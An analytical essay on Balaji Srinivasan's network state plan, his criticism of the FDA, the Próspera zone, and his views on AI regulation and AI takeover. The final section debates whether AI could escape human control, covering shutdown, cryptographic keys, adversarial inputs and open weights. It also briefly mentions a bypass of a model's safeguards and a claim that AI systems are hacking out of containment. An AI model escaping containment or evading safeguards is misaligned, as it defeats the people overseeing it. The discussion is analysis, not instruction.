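# Balaji Srinivasan's network state and the plan to leave regulation behind to build AI and other technology

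## What a network state is and where the idea came from

Balaji Srinivasan is an American-born entrepreneur and investor who argues that technologists should leave countries whose regulators block their work and start new societies elsewhere. He calls such a society a network state, meaning a community that forms online, buys land in many places and eventually wins recognition from existing governments, along with the right to make some of its own laws. He set out the plan in his 2022 book, *The Network State*, and has since applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. In 2024 he opened the Network School, a campus in Malaysia for people who want to start such societies.

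Srinivasan trained as an engineer at Stanford University and in 2007 co-founded Counsyl, a company that tested prospective parents for inherited diseases. In 2013 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought one of his start-ups in 2018 and made him its first chief technology officer, a post he left the following year. US regulators have a large say over what companies may sell in both genetic testing and cryptocurrency.

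### Exit, voice and the 2013 talk

The plan starts from a distinction that the economist Albert Hirschman drew in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an institution that people depend on gets worse, they can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. If a café starts serving bad coffee, a regular can complain to the owner or go to the café across the street. Citizens can likewise vote or emigrate, but emigrating is much harder than changing cafés.

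In October 2013 Srinivasan based a talk on this, "Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit", which he gave to founders at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. He called the United States the "Microsoft of nations". He also named four cities the "Paper Belt", a play on the Rust Belt, the region of the northern US that declined when its factories closed. In *How Tech Libertarians Fell in Love with US Government*, the historian Quinn Slobodian (2024) lists the cities' sources of power: laws and regulation in Washington, higher education in Boston, entertainment in Los Angeles, and publishing and advertising in New York. Srinivasan expected the Paper Belt to resist the technology companies that were taking over its business.

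*Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported that Srinivasan thought technologists could argue back but should be ready to leave, in a way that let people who liked the old system keep it. He also thought that exit strengthens voice, because complaints get more attention when many people are leaving.

On where they might go, Srinivasan cited a suggestion by Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, that the world "set aside" some part of itself for experiments without regulation. But much of the talk was about tools that can work anywhere. He predicted that 3D printers would let people make objects that governments had banned, bitcoin would put their savings out of a government's reach, and remotely controlled robots would let them act in a country without crossing its border. Unlike holding bitcoin, creating Page's experimental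 region would require a state's agreement.

A month later, in an essay for *Wired* called *Software is Reorganizing the World* (2013), Srinivasan tried to explain how such a place might come about. He pointed out that people who met online were already gathering in person: ten in a shared house for a year, a hundred at a start-up incubator for a few months, a thousand at a programming conference for a few days. He saw no upper limit on the numbers or the length of stay, so he extrapolated to "cloud towns, then cloud cities, and ultimately cloud countries". The essay is vague on how a gathering would come to have its own laws. Srinivasan listed sites others had suggested, including Page's regions, floating cities and a colony on Mars, and wrote that the site mattered far less than the people.

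The phrase "network state" dates from 2015, when Srinivasan used it in a conversation with Toomas Hendrik Ilves, then president of Estonia. Estonia had recently begun its e-residency programme, which gives foreigners a government-issued digital identity they can use to set up and run an Estonian company from abroad. Srinivasan was one of the first three e-residents, and he saw the programme as a precedent because people could join it over the internet while living elsewhere. The precedent is modest because the Estonian government created the scheme itself, and e-residents still live under the laws of whatever country they are in.

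In a 2017 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, Srinivasan also described an "inverse Amish". The Amish are a Christian community in North America who live peaceably beside their neighbours while declining much modern technology. Srinivasan imagined a group that would be just as peaceable but live "in the future", trying out technology their neighbours had not yet adopted. The comparison makes the idea sound easier than it is, because a community can usually give up a technology without asking anyone, while using one that regulators have not approved is often illegal.

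### The definition

Srinivasan's early one-sentence definition of a network state, published on his site 1729 (2021), described a social network with a leader, a purpose, a cryptocurrency, a feeling of nationhood and a plan to buy land jointly. It did not mention other governments, but the one-sentence definition in *The Network State* describes a "highly aligned online community" that can act as a group, crowdfunds land around the world and "eventually gains diplomatic recognition from pre-existing states".

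A moral principle aligns the members. In a chapter called *The One Commandment*, Srinivasan advises each founder to pick a single issue on which the rest of the world has gone wrong and build the society around correcting it. One of his examples is a society that treats sugar as a poison and bans it. He recommends changing only one rule because, he writes, nobody can redesign a whole society from scratch and others would stop anyone who tried, whereas a group that changes one rule can test it on volunteers. He thinks a society needs at least one commandment because people endure hardship more readily for a cause than for money. He cites the historian Paul Johnson's observation that the religious colonies in early America had the commitment to survive brutal winters, while the for-profit ones failed.

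The founder of a network state has a great deal of power. In the chapter *On Network States*, Srinivasan compares the position to that of a start-up's chief executive, who needs control to make hard decisions quickly. Members accept the founder's rule by signing a "social smart contract", an agreement in software that gives the society's administrators limited power over a member's digital accounts. Their main protection is that they can leave. Srinivasan does not insist on elections. He contrasts a "51% democracy", where a majority outvotes everyone else, with a "100% democracy", where everybody has chosen to join and may go at any time. Hirschman's exit is therefore how people leave their old country, and it also largely replaces voting inside the new society.

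### The seven steps

In *The Network State*, Srinivasan considers six other ways to start a country before presenting his own: elections, revolutions, wars, micronations, floating settlements and space. To found a micronation, somebody plants a flag on disputed ground or an old sea platform and declares independence. He thinks this fails because a micronation has land but no people. His slogan for the alternative is "cloud first, land last". Its steps, and what each one adds, are as follows.

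1. A founder gathers an online community that has larger ambitions, which Srinivasan calls a startup society. Anyone can do this. The founder's authority comes from people choosing to follow.
2. The community organises itself into a "network union", a group that can act together. Members might find each other jobs, buy goods in bulk or bargain with companies and governments.
3. Members begin to meet in person, in larger numbers and for longer each time, and they build an internal economy in cryptocurrency. The meetings create trust, and the economy creates funds.
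4. With those funds the members crowdfund apartments, houses and perhaps whole towns, where they live together.
5. The society links these properties into a "network archipelago", wherever in the world they happen to be, and members get in with a digital passport. It can now grow one apartment at a time, and a hostile government can reach only the part within its own borders.
6. The society runs a census on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that outsiders can check. It counts people, income and property. A new society has every reason to exaggerate its size, so Srinivasan wants figures that a sceptical government can verify.
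7. The society negotiates diplomatic recognition from at least one existing government, followed by a gradual increase in sovereignty. Only at this point is it a network state.

Srinivasan gives varying figures for how big a society must be before a government will take it seriously. At one point he suggests 100,000 people with ten square kilometres of property and more than ten billion dollars in annual income, which is over $100,000 a person, so the members would have to be well off. Elsewhere he talks of one to ten million people, and notes that 55% of the 193 member states of the United Nations have populations below ten million. A network state of that size would be as populous as many existing countries, but that doesn't give a government a reason to recognise it. The Kurds, whom Srinivasan mentions as a stateless nation, number in the tens of millions and still have no recognised state.

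### Where power over law begins

The first six steps need no government's consent beyond the ordinary permissions that any club, business or property buyer needs. They also give the society no power over law. If a startup society buys an apartment block in Lisbon, Portuguese law still applies there, and the residents answer to the Portuguese police and tax office. The society can make house rules and enforce them by contract. Srinivasan imagines that it might freeze a misbehaving member's deposit and lock them out of its buildings for a time. He leaves real crimes to the surrounding country. He also writes that without recognition, "You certainly can't write new regulations for your jurisdiction".

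A society following Srinivasan's plan first gains power over law at step seven, when a government recognizes it, so everything he promises about escaping regulators depends on that step. He calls the first government to grant recognition the "bootstrap recognizer" and compares it to El Salvador, which made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021. He advises every society that wants recognition to have a theory of which government will grant it first.

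In the footnotes to *The Network State*, Srinivasan treats recognition loosely. He says the first government to grant it might be a city or a province, and he counts even a friendly press release from a city as progress. But a press release doesn't change any law, and a city can't waive national laws, so a society that wants to escape a particular regulation has to deal with the government that controls it. Srinivasan also accepts that recognition is "a negotiation, not a blank check". A state can withdraw it, for example if the new society legalises heroin.

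A network state's land is also scattered across many countries, and a government that recognises it can lift only its own laws, on its own territory. Apartments in other countries would still be subject to those countries' laws.

In Econlib's *Balaji-land*, the economist Arnold Kling doubts that his neighbours would exempt him from local taxes, or from rules on alcohol sales and on shops in residential streets, just because his house had joined a network state. Each existing government would have to agree to such exemptions separately, and until then, Kling writes, a network state would amount to an international club or a corporate loyalty programme.

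Srinivasan can accept much of this, because he does not think every startup society needs to reach step seven. How far a society must go depends on its commandment. He describes a guild that defends its members when online mobs try to get them fired, which can do all its work as a network union at step two. The sugar-free society and another that switches off the internet every night from nine to nine need buildings, but no change in the law. His example of a society that needs a legal change is a zone outside the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where people could buy and sell medical products the agency has not approved.

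That reply works for diets and guilds, but it is less help to technologists who want to escape regulation, the people Srinivasan most often has in mind. He wants new countries partly because he thinks some technologies, above all life extension, need places with a different tolerance for risk. He also blames regulation for holding back innovation in medicine, robotics and energy. A community can organise, raise money and buy property without solving any of these problems, because the rules bind its members wherever they live until a government lifts them.

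### How it differs from a special economic zone

Governments already create special economic zones, which are areas with different rules from the rest of the country, usually lower taxes and lighter regulation of trade and business. China did this in Shenzhen in 1980. The government picks the land and writes the rules, and companies and residents come afterwards. The Point, a magazine, contrasts network states with charter cities, which are new settlements that have their own system of government and also begin with land.

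Srinivasan reverses the order, because he thinks a people should form first and then write laws that record what it already agrees on. He advises against negotiating sovereignty at the outset. Waiting could also improve the community's bargaining position, since a founder with a plan and no followers has little to offer a government, while a community with a hundred thousand members and a large income can offer investment and taxpayers, and can talk to several governments at once.

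At step seven, a startup society starts to resemble a special economic zone. A government that lets the society follow its own medical or business rules on a piece of land will have to pass a law or issue a decree, creating something very like a zone, which it can also abolish. The society would still differ from an ordinary zone because it existed before the deal. If the government changed its mind, the members could move their money and organisation, though not their buildings, to another country.

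## Escaping the Food and Drug Administration: the book's main example

In *The Network State*, Srinivasan calls his zone outside the FDA's authority the "post-FDA society". Its One Commandment is that anyone may buy or sell any medical product without interference from a third party. For Americans that third party is the FDA, which requires a company to show, usually through large clinical trials, that a new drug is safe and works before selling it in the United States.

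The early stages are easy. The founder gathers people online around a history of the harm the FDA has done, hands out T-shirts as the AIDS activists of ACT UP did, and shows every recruit *Dallas Buyers Club*, a film about a man with AIDS who smuggles unapproved drugs into Texas. The members could raise money and buy a clinic, but they couldn't use it to sell unapproved drugs as they intended, because federal law forbids such sales even if the buyer and seller have signed a contract accepting the risk.

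So the society needs a government behind it, and Srinivasan suggests two ways to get one. Abroad, it might rely on a regulator such as Malta's to support a new set of medical rules. In the United States, a governor might declare a "sanctuary state for biomedicine", which would decline to enforce the FDA's rules just as sanctuary cities decline to enforce federal immigration law. The society would then keep existing American law and add only the right to buy and sell any treatment.

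Neither route gets him that far. A sanctuary city can stop its own police from helping federal immigration officers, but the officers can still make arrests there. The FDA likewise has its own inspectors, and federal prosecutors can charge a seller without the state's help. Many states have legalised cannabis despite the federal ban, but the arrangement lasts only as long as the federal government chooses not to enforce that ban. Montana went some way towards doing the same for medicine in 2025, when it passed a law to license clinics that offer drugs after only the first, small round of human trials. Federal law still applies to those clinics. Malta belongs to the European Union, so a company that wants to market a gene therapy there has to go through the EU's medicines agency. A government outside the EU would have more freedom to set its own rules, but American members would have to fly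 in for treatment.

The sugar-free society and the one that goes offline every night face fewer legal obstacles, because nobody needs a permit to keep sugar out or to build a room that blocks wireless signals. But Srinivasan suggests that the sugar-free society might later buy metformin in bulk for its members. Metformin is a diabetes drug that requires a prescription in the US, so the society would then have to deal with the FDA too.

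### Srinivasan's case against the agency

Srinivasan's main complaint about the FDA is that its delays cause deaths nobody notices. People harmed by a dangerous drug know what hurt them, but those who die waiting for a good drug to be approved may never have heard of it. He made the argument in The Network State Podcast's *The Don't Die Network State with Bryan Johnson* (2026), a conversation with an entrepreneur known for trying to slow his own ageing. If the FDA takes six years too long to approve a drug, Srinivasan said, he blames it for all the illness and death in between, because the drug was the same at the start of those years as at the end. He has thought of running advertisements to find people who lost a parent or sibling during such a delay, and telling them about the drug.

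He once had a chance to change the agency from inside. Slobodian writes in Project Syndicate that Srinivasan was a candidate to lead the FDA in early 2017, when Donald Trump had brought in Srinivasan's friend Peter Thiel, the technology investor, to help choose his cabinet. Srinivasan deleted his Twitter history, which included years of attacks on the government. The job went to Scott Gottlieb, a doctor and former deputy commissioner of the agency.

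In the conversation with Johnson, which came out in January 2026, Srinivasan proposed bypassing the FDA by finding a jurisdiction that welcomed longevity treatments. He offered a million-dollar prize for bringing a treatment with visible effects into legal use somewhere. The winner would need a published paper, open data and a law that permits the treatment. Patients would waive their claims, much as a test pilot accepts the risk of a crash. Regulators could test only for safety, which he said was cheap, and skip the far more expensive tests of whether a drug works. Genetic tests would identify people likely to react badly, and patients worldwide would pool their results.

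Srinivasan wants visible effects because people believe what they can see. His model is Ozempic, whose users can tell they are losing weight. Johnson agreed that American rules had nearly paralyzed medicine, but he conceded more than Srinivasan did, granting that regulators are trying to keep people safe, that people left to themselves would not always choose well, and that results in mice are hard to repeat in humans. When Srinivasan asked what had the best visible effects, Johnson named skin treatments, hyperbaric oxygen and the combined effect of good sleep, exercise and nutrition. Americans can already get all of these, but a new jurisdiction would matter for the gene and cell therapies he thought most promising.

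### Do the FDA's rules cost lives?

Serious economic research supports the complaint. Until 1962, a US company had to show only that a new drug was safe. Congress then also required proof that it worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that this requirement cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He found little evidence that the drugs introduced after the change were any better, and concluded that patients had lost overall. Other countries also saw fewer new drugs in those years, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole fall. But it very likely explains some of it, since trials cost money that some drugs will never earn back.

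The criticism that the FDA is slower than other countries' regulators is weaker than it used to be. In the 1970s Americans waited years for some drugs that British doctors were already prescribing. But in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. *Regulatory Review of New Therapeutic Agents* (2017), by Nicholas Downing, Audrey Zhang and Joseph Ross, found a median review time of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European Medicines Agency for drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. On those figures, a society that swapped the FDA for the regime in Malta, which is in the EU, would have waited longer for reviews.

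The same figures weaken Srinivasan's six-year example. He counts from when the company submits its application, but the FDA's review now usually takes about a year or less. Most of the wait comes earlier, while the company runs its trials. Deaths during those years can't simply be blamed on the FDA, because the trials are needed to find out which drugs work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a fair count of the patients who died waiting for a successful drug would also include the patients who were better off without the failed ones.

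Srinivasan's proposal to test drugs only for safety deserves more attention, since it would remove the biggest expense and the US didn't require proof of efficacy until 1962. Doctors also prescribe approved drugs for uses the FDA never assessed, which account for around a fifth of US prescriptions. Thalidomide isn't quite the counterexample it is usually taken to be, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market under the old safety rule. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe.

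Flecainide and encainide make a better example. Both drugs suppress irregular heartbeats, and doctors gave them to people who had survived heart attacks, reasonably expecting that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. They could see on a monitor that the irregular beats had gone. But when researchers compared the drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. The FDA had already approved both drugs, so the case counts against the agency, but it counts much more against Srinivasan's faith in visible effects. No doctor could have spotted the danger from one patient's results, because people who have had a heart attack sometimes die without taking the drugs. Even Ozempic reached the market through large trials and FDA approval, and Johnson brought up the lawsuits that link drugs of its type to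 blindness.

Astral Codex Ten's *Beyond "Abolish The FDA"* covers the practical questions raised by letting shops sell everything freely. A slightly wrong dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, can make a patient bleed to death, and some older antidepressants make it dangerous to eat cheese. Labels can warn people, but somebody has to decide which side effects to list, and at present the FDA does. Srinivasan has a partial answer for warfarin, because a genetic test can help set the dose, but this doesn't address the antidepressants' interaction with cheese. A society without the FDA would soon need an office to do much of the FDA's work.

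### Próspera

The closest thing to a real test of this idea is Próspera, a charter city in a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. A clinic there that carried insurance could adopt the medical regulations of one of several dozen foreign countries, or propose its own rules to the zone's authorities. Vitalik Buterin, in *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, describes the zone as home to biotech start-ups that sell treatments not yet available in the US. In 2023 Johnson travelled there for a gene therapy from a company called Minicircle, meant to raise his level of follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reported that Próspera had signed a biotechnology agreement with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA. But no large controlled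 trial has shown that any treatment sold in the zone lengthens life.

Próspera's legal status is disputed. Honduras's Supreme Court struck down an earlier zone law in 2012. Congress then removed four of the judges and passed a similar law, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026). The court struck down that law too in September 2024, as Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reported. The zone's administration, Próspera ZEDE, says the ruling cannot apply to it retroactively and that a trade treaty protects its rules for 50 years. Its owners have also brought an arbitration claim against Honduras, which IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts at $10.8 billion. In July 2026 the economy ministry signed an agreement that treats Próspera as a go-between for foreign investors. Pineda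 (2026), in *Próspera*, asked why the government was lending legitimacy to an unconstitutional zone. Two months after the agreement, the state attorney's office accused Próspera executives of treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. That same week Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, told investors that the zones "remain legally void". Winning the arbitration might bring the investors money, but it would not give a clinic the legal right to treat patients.

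### Objections to leaving

Dave Karpf, in *The Tech Barons have a blueprint drawn in crayon*, thinks Srinivasan is wrong to treat governments as start-ups. States deal with fires, schools, electricity and people who can't stand each other, and they have obligations to citizens that a club doesn't have to its members. Karpf also asks who will clean the houses and deliver the packages in a network state, and whether those people will have rights. Srinivasan can reply that he isn't trying to replace city services. A network state member's flat in Lisbon still uses the city's sewers, and its owners still pay local taxes. But the members would then be keeping the host state's services while asking to drop some of its rules, and the host would have to agree. The reply also leaves the question about workers' rights unanswered. Srinivasan's "100% democracy" rests on the consent of people who joined,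 and the cleaners at a post-FDA clinic may not be members.

Karpf also worries that such a society would use its contracts to sign up desperate patients, or people who don't understand what they are agreeing to. Srinivasan answers that adults may already skydive, bungee jump and join the army, so it makes little sense to forbid a risk that might improve their health. This is persuasive for somebody like Johnson, who has money, advisers and no illness pressuring him to accept the risk, but less so for a person dying of cancer. A bungee operator can say how many customers have died, while the seller of an untested drug doesn't know and has a reason not to find out. Some dying patients would reasonably take the chance anyway, and since 2018 federal law has let people with life-threatening illnesses seek drugs that have passed early safety trials. A right to sell "any medical product" goes much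 further, because it would also protect sellers of useless ones.

Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more sympathetic. In *What do I think about network states?* (2022) he considers whether they could give cryptocurrency a wider political purpose, as a way to organise large groups of people. He worries about the founder's power. He is content for one person to run a small community but finds very large centralised ones terrifying, and he doubts that freedom to leave is enough protection, because people stay where everyone else is. He wants members to gain power as the society grows, sometimes through ordinary voting. The Defiant reported Srinivasan's reply that the concept was flexible enough to include these changes. That is true, but it doesn't require founders to make them. Leaving is even harder for a member halfway through a medical treatment that is illegal everywhere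 else.

Slobodian doubts that the advocates of exit are sincere. He says they oppose the state until it becomes their customer. Thiel wrote in 2009 about escaping politics, but Palantir, the data company he co-founded, now gets nearly half its revenue from public money. Srinivasan's deleted tweets fit this pattern, although his interest in running the FDA in 2017 can be read more charitably. Someone who believes the FDA's delays kill people has an obvious reason to want to run it, and could try to reform the agency and still leave if that failed.

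The "Freedom Cities" proposal only partly fits Slobodian's account. As a candidate in 2023, Trump proposed building up to ten new cities on federal land. By 2025 a lobbying group with ties to Próspera was pressing for the cities to be exempt from federal regulators, with anti-ageing trials among the intended uses. As Slobodian might have predicted, people who had talked of leaving America were now asking the federal government for land. But they wanted relief from regulation, as Srinivasan has since 2013, and a government contract would not give them that. Federal land alone would not remove the FDA's authority either. Congress would have to change the law, so supporters of Freedom Cities need votes, and their scheme is a case of voice as much as exit.

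ACT UP, whose T-shirts Srinivasan wants to copy, relied on voice. Its members protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, learned how drug trials worked and pushed the agency to move faster. In 1992 the FDA created a quicker route to approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. Srinivasan can fairly answer that patients died while the activists argued, and that the buyers' clubs got drugs to some people sooner. Still, the change ACT UP helped win applied to patients across the country, including those who could not have afforded to move.

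Favourable readers care more about the freedom to experiment. A review from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) treats network states as a possible route to a revival of liberalism, while acknowledging that illiberal founders could use the same design. The idea is attractive because people who want looser drug laws would not have to win over a majority that is happy with the present ones, and their neighbours could keep the FDA. City Journal compares Srinivasan's project with Zionism, whose first congress drew 208 people about half a century before the founding of Israel. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a movement because it is small. But centuries of persecution united Zionists much more strongly than frustration with drug approvals is likely to unite the citizens of a network state.

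Srinivasan also thinks that exit can help the people who stay behind. In *The Network State* he argues that successful rivals push old systems to reform, and says the success of Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan persuaded Deng Xiaoping to adopt capitalism in China. A medical zone might likewise push the FDA to reform if outsiders could trust its results. To earn that trust, its clinics would have to record every patient's outcome, including the failures, and compare these outcomes with those of similar people who didn't get the treatment. The prize he offered Johnson's field asks for open data and a paper, which would help. But such comparisons are a large part of why efficacy trials are expensive, and he wants to let sellers skip them.

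## Srinivasan on AI: US rules and the countries that might not apply them

Srinivasan expects the US government to do to AI what he thinks the FDA has done to medicine. He made the case in *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he dated on air to 11 December 2023. Six weeks earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order with a rule that applied to AI models trained using more than 10^26 calculations. Srinivasan likened this compute threshold to the remark, wrongly credited to Bill Gates, that 640 kilobytes of memory should be enough for everybody.

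The threshold was high for its time. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, could do about 10^15 operations a second, and training runs achieved perhaps 40% of that speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would have taken about 29,000 of these chips a hundred days. Outside estimates put every model then on the market below the threshold.

Srinivasan didn't find this reassuring, because he expected the rules to spread. He told the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, that the first US income tax forms were simple and affected only the very rich. He predicted a "software FDA", a regulator whose permission companies would need to build or release AI. He said fear of killer robots would lead to a million rules about setting up servers, just as fear of nuclear terrorism had led to security queues at US airports.

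He also thought that officials wanted to control AI and didn't care about its safety. As evidence, he said that the US government had been credibly accused of funding the research in Wuhan that produced the Covid virus, that it had risked nuclear war with Russia over Ukraine, and that nobody had been punished for either. The origin of the virus is still disputed. Even if he is right about both, his examples show that governments can be reckless, which is a reason to distrust their competence but little evidence of why they want to regulate AI.

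Srinivasan uses nuclear power as his example of where such regulation leads. American regulators required radiation risks to be "as low as reasonably achievable", and in his account they kept adding safety measures until nuclear electricity lost its price advantage. The country ended up with nuclear weapons but far fewer power stations than it could have had. Regulation did hurt the industry, but so did high interest rates and badly managed construction. France built most of its reactors in about fifteen years and gets around two-thirds of its electricity from them. So the choice of country can matter as much as Srinivasan thinks, but in France a state-owned company built the reactors with firm government support.

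Srinivasan concluded that technologists needed their own government. The computer scientist Alan Kay had said that people who are serious about software should make their own hardware. Srinivasan extended this to "if you're really serious about technology, you need your own sovereignty", because the law determines whether anyone may run the hardware.

Biden's order was milder than the "compute ban" Srinivasan described. It only required companies above the threshold to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

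### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own AI order, after weeks of talk in Washington about an "FDA for AI". Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). Companies could volunteer their models for testing, and the government would develop a benchmark to judge when a model had become dangerous.

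Later that month Anthropic widened access to two new models, Fable and Mythos. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The administration responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce this, so it switched the models off for everyone. They were unavailable for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The government had lifted the controls on Fable by 2 July, when Kahn (2026) reported its return in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*. OpenAI meanwhile delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House’s request.

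Critics concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. Londoño (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it may be worse than an FDA, since the real FDA has to decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. In Anthropic's case, another company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the government gave its evidence verbally, and the public found out from the press. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a model had to do to pass.

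The critics are mostly right, though the legal force came from the export controls, not the June order, and OpenAI was responding to a request. It had good reason to agree, having just watched a competitor lose its best products for three weeks. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release.

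Srinivasan's forecast was therefore fairly accurate about the result but wrong about the cause. The US government began deciding which models could go on sale two and a half years after he said it would. But he had blamed "Blue America", his name for the Democratic-leaning professions that AI threatens, and expected a threshold that would gradually fall. Instead, a Republican president scrapped the threshold and then restricted particular models because of what they could do. The delays were also far shorter than a drug trial, although weeks matter more in AI. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball as saying that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release.

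The June restrictions were aimed at foreigners, which is a problem for anyone planning to leave the US. When Mythos returned, it went first to about a hundred vetted partners, according to The AI Daily Brief's *Mythos Comes Back But Not for Everyone* (2026). An engineer who had moved abroad to escape American regulation would have been among the last to get access.

### Three spheres and "generic AI"

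In 2023 Srinivasan expected the technology world to split into three spheres, which he labelled NYT, CCP and BTC, after the *New York Times*, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin. American companies would build AI under American regulation. Chinese companies would have the cleanest data, because their government can order a whole population to supply it. Everyone else would build decentralized AI, which no single government or company can switch off or restrict. He expected Indians and Israelis to be prominent in this third sphere and cryptocurrency fortunes to fund it.

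Srinivasan suggested that India allow "generic AI" in the same way it had allowed generic drugs. Indian companies had built a huge industry in those drugs by refusing, as he put it, to obey Western patents. Developers would train models in India on every book, song and Hollywood film, and copyright owners would have to sue them in Indian courts. He had discussed the idea with a founder of Flipkart, the Indian online retailer.

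The precedents Srinivasan cites are less encouraging than he suggests. India's generic drug makers were obeying Indian law, which from the early 1970s let companies patent a process for making a medicine but not the medicine itself. India had to change that law in 2005 to comply with World Trade Organization rules, which also cover copyright. Spotify, his other precedent, signed licences with the big record labels and gave them shares, though he thought it survived because it was far from the American record industry.

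India hasn't become a copyright haven either. At the end of 2025, its Copyright Act had no specific exception for AI training, and the news agency ANI was suing OpenAI in Delhi. That December, a government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would give developers the access Srinivasan wanted. They could train on any work they had obtained lawfully, and its owner couldn't refuse, but they would have to pay royalties.

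The United States has moved closer to his position. In September 2026, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, its government filed a statement supporting the view that AI training is fair use. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, reports the filing and counts 142 American lawsuits over AI and copyright. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. Judges can disagree with the government, so the question is open, but on this issue a developer might now do better in California than in India.

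The third sphere also depends on the second. Decentralized AI usually means open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers that make up a model so that anyone can run or alter it. In *Personal, Private, Programmable*, a talk given on 17 June 2026, Srinivasan (2026) said that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, and the first examples he gave were Chinese. So the AI that he hopes will free people from both Washington and Beijing comes largely from companies that Beijing can regulate. Beijing could stop those companies from publishing new models, though it can't recall the ones they have already published.

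### Why he doubts an AI takeover

Labenz agreed with much of the politics but objected that it assumed AI would remain an ordinary technology. If AI systems became more capable than any person within ten years, he argued, a lawsuit in India over film rights would hardly matter. Srinivasan replied with several reasons for thinking AI will stay under human control for a long time.

Some of these limits are mathematical. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If a forecast's initial error ε grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every τ days, the forecast stays within an acceptable error Δ for about τ ln(Δ/ε) days. Measuring ten times more precisely adds only 2.3τ days. Srinivasan is right that intelligence can't remove this limit, and he suggests that people could deliberately design systems to be unpredictable. But humans can't predict turbulence either,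 and some have taken over countries, so the limit doesn't rule out an AI doing the same.

Srinivasan argues from cryptography that an AI can fake a photograph but not a digital signature, unless it has the private key. He thinks that by the time there are enough robots to be dangerous, their owners will control them with separate keys, so no single AI could command them all. In a later essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, he writes that AI "provably" can't solve cryptographic equations, but nobody has proved this. Cryptographers rely on problems for which nobody has published a fast solution, and an AI that is good at mathematics might find one. It could also steal a key or exploit a bug in the software that handles it. In June 2026 Srinivasan predicted a wave of AI attacks on blockchains, though he expected the blockchains that survived to be much more secure.

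He also argued that an AI needs people. To keep running without them, it would have to mine ore, build data centres and defend them, which would take hundreds of millions of robots. It couldn't hypnotise people into helping either, because they have different interests and may refuse orders. He said Bitcoin is the closest thing to a program nobody can turn off, and it exists only because millions of people keep it going. But they do so because it pays them, so an AI that earned money for its helpers might be just as hard to turn off.

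Srinivasan pointed out that Apple, Google and Microsoft can send updates to a billion devices, so a few executives could probably shut down a rogue program. The June 2026 shutdown supports him on closed models, since Anthropic was able to cut off all its users. But his argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which he likes because no executive can delete every copy once thousands of people have them. Butterick thinks most talk of rogue AI is science fiction, but writes that AI systems hacking their way out of containment is "already happening".

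Srinivasan has a different safeguard for models with open weights. Researchers have long known that a layer of static, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Labenz told him about a similar attack on a Go program that could beat any human. (They called it AlphaGo, but it was KataGo, an open-source program.) Researchers had found a strategy that beat the program but that a good human player would defeat easily. Srinivasan conjectured that anyone with a model's weights could always find inputs that break it, so "open weights means safety". Labenz agreed that no known design was immune. But access to the weights also lets people remove a model's safeguards. And a defender who finds an input that breaks a model still has to get it to the right machine, whose owner may be filtering for such inputs.

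Labenz thought Srinivasan's picture of a takeover was too narrow. Srinivasan kept asking for the "actuator", the thing that would physically kill somebody, and could think only of a drone or a radicalised human. Labenz answered that people have driven species extinct mostly by taking over their habitat, seldom by hunting them. He cited a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical cases, in which an AI alone diagnosed better than doctors using the AI. If that became normal across the economy, people could lose control without any battle. Srinivasan agreed that the economic disruption would be massive, but counted it as part of the "normal world".

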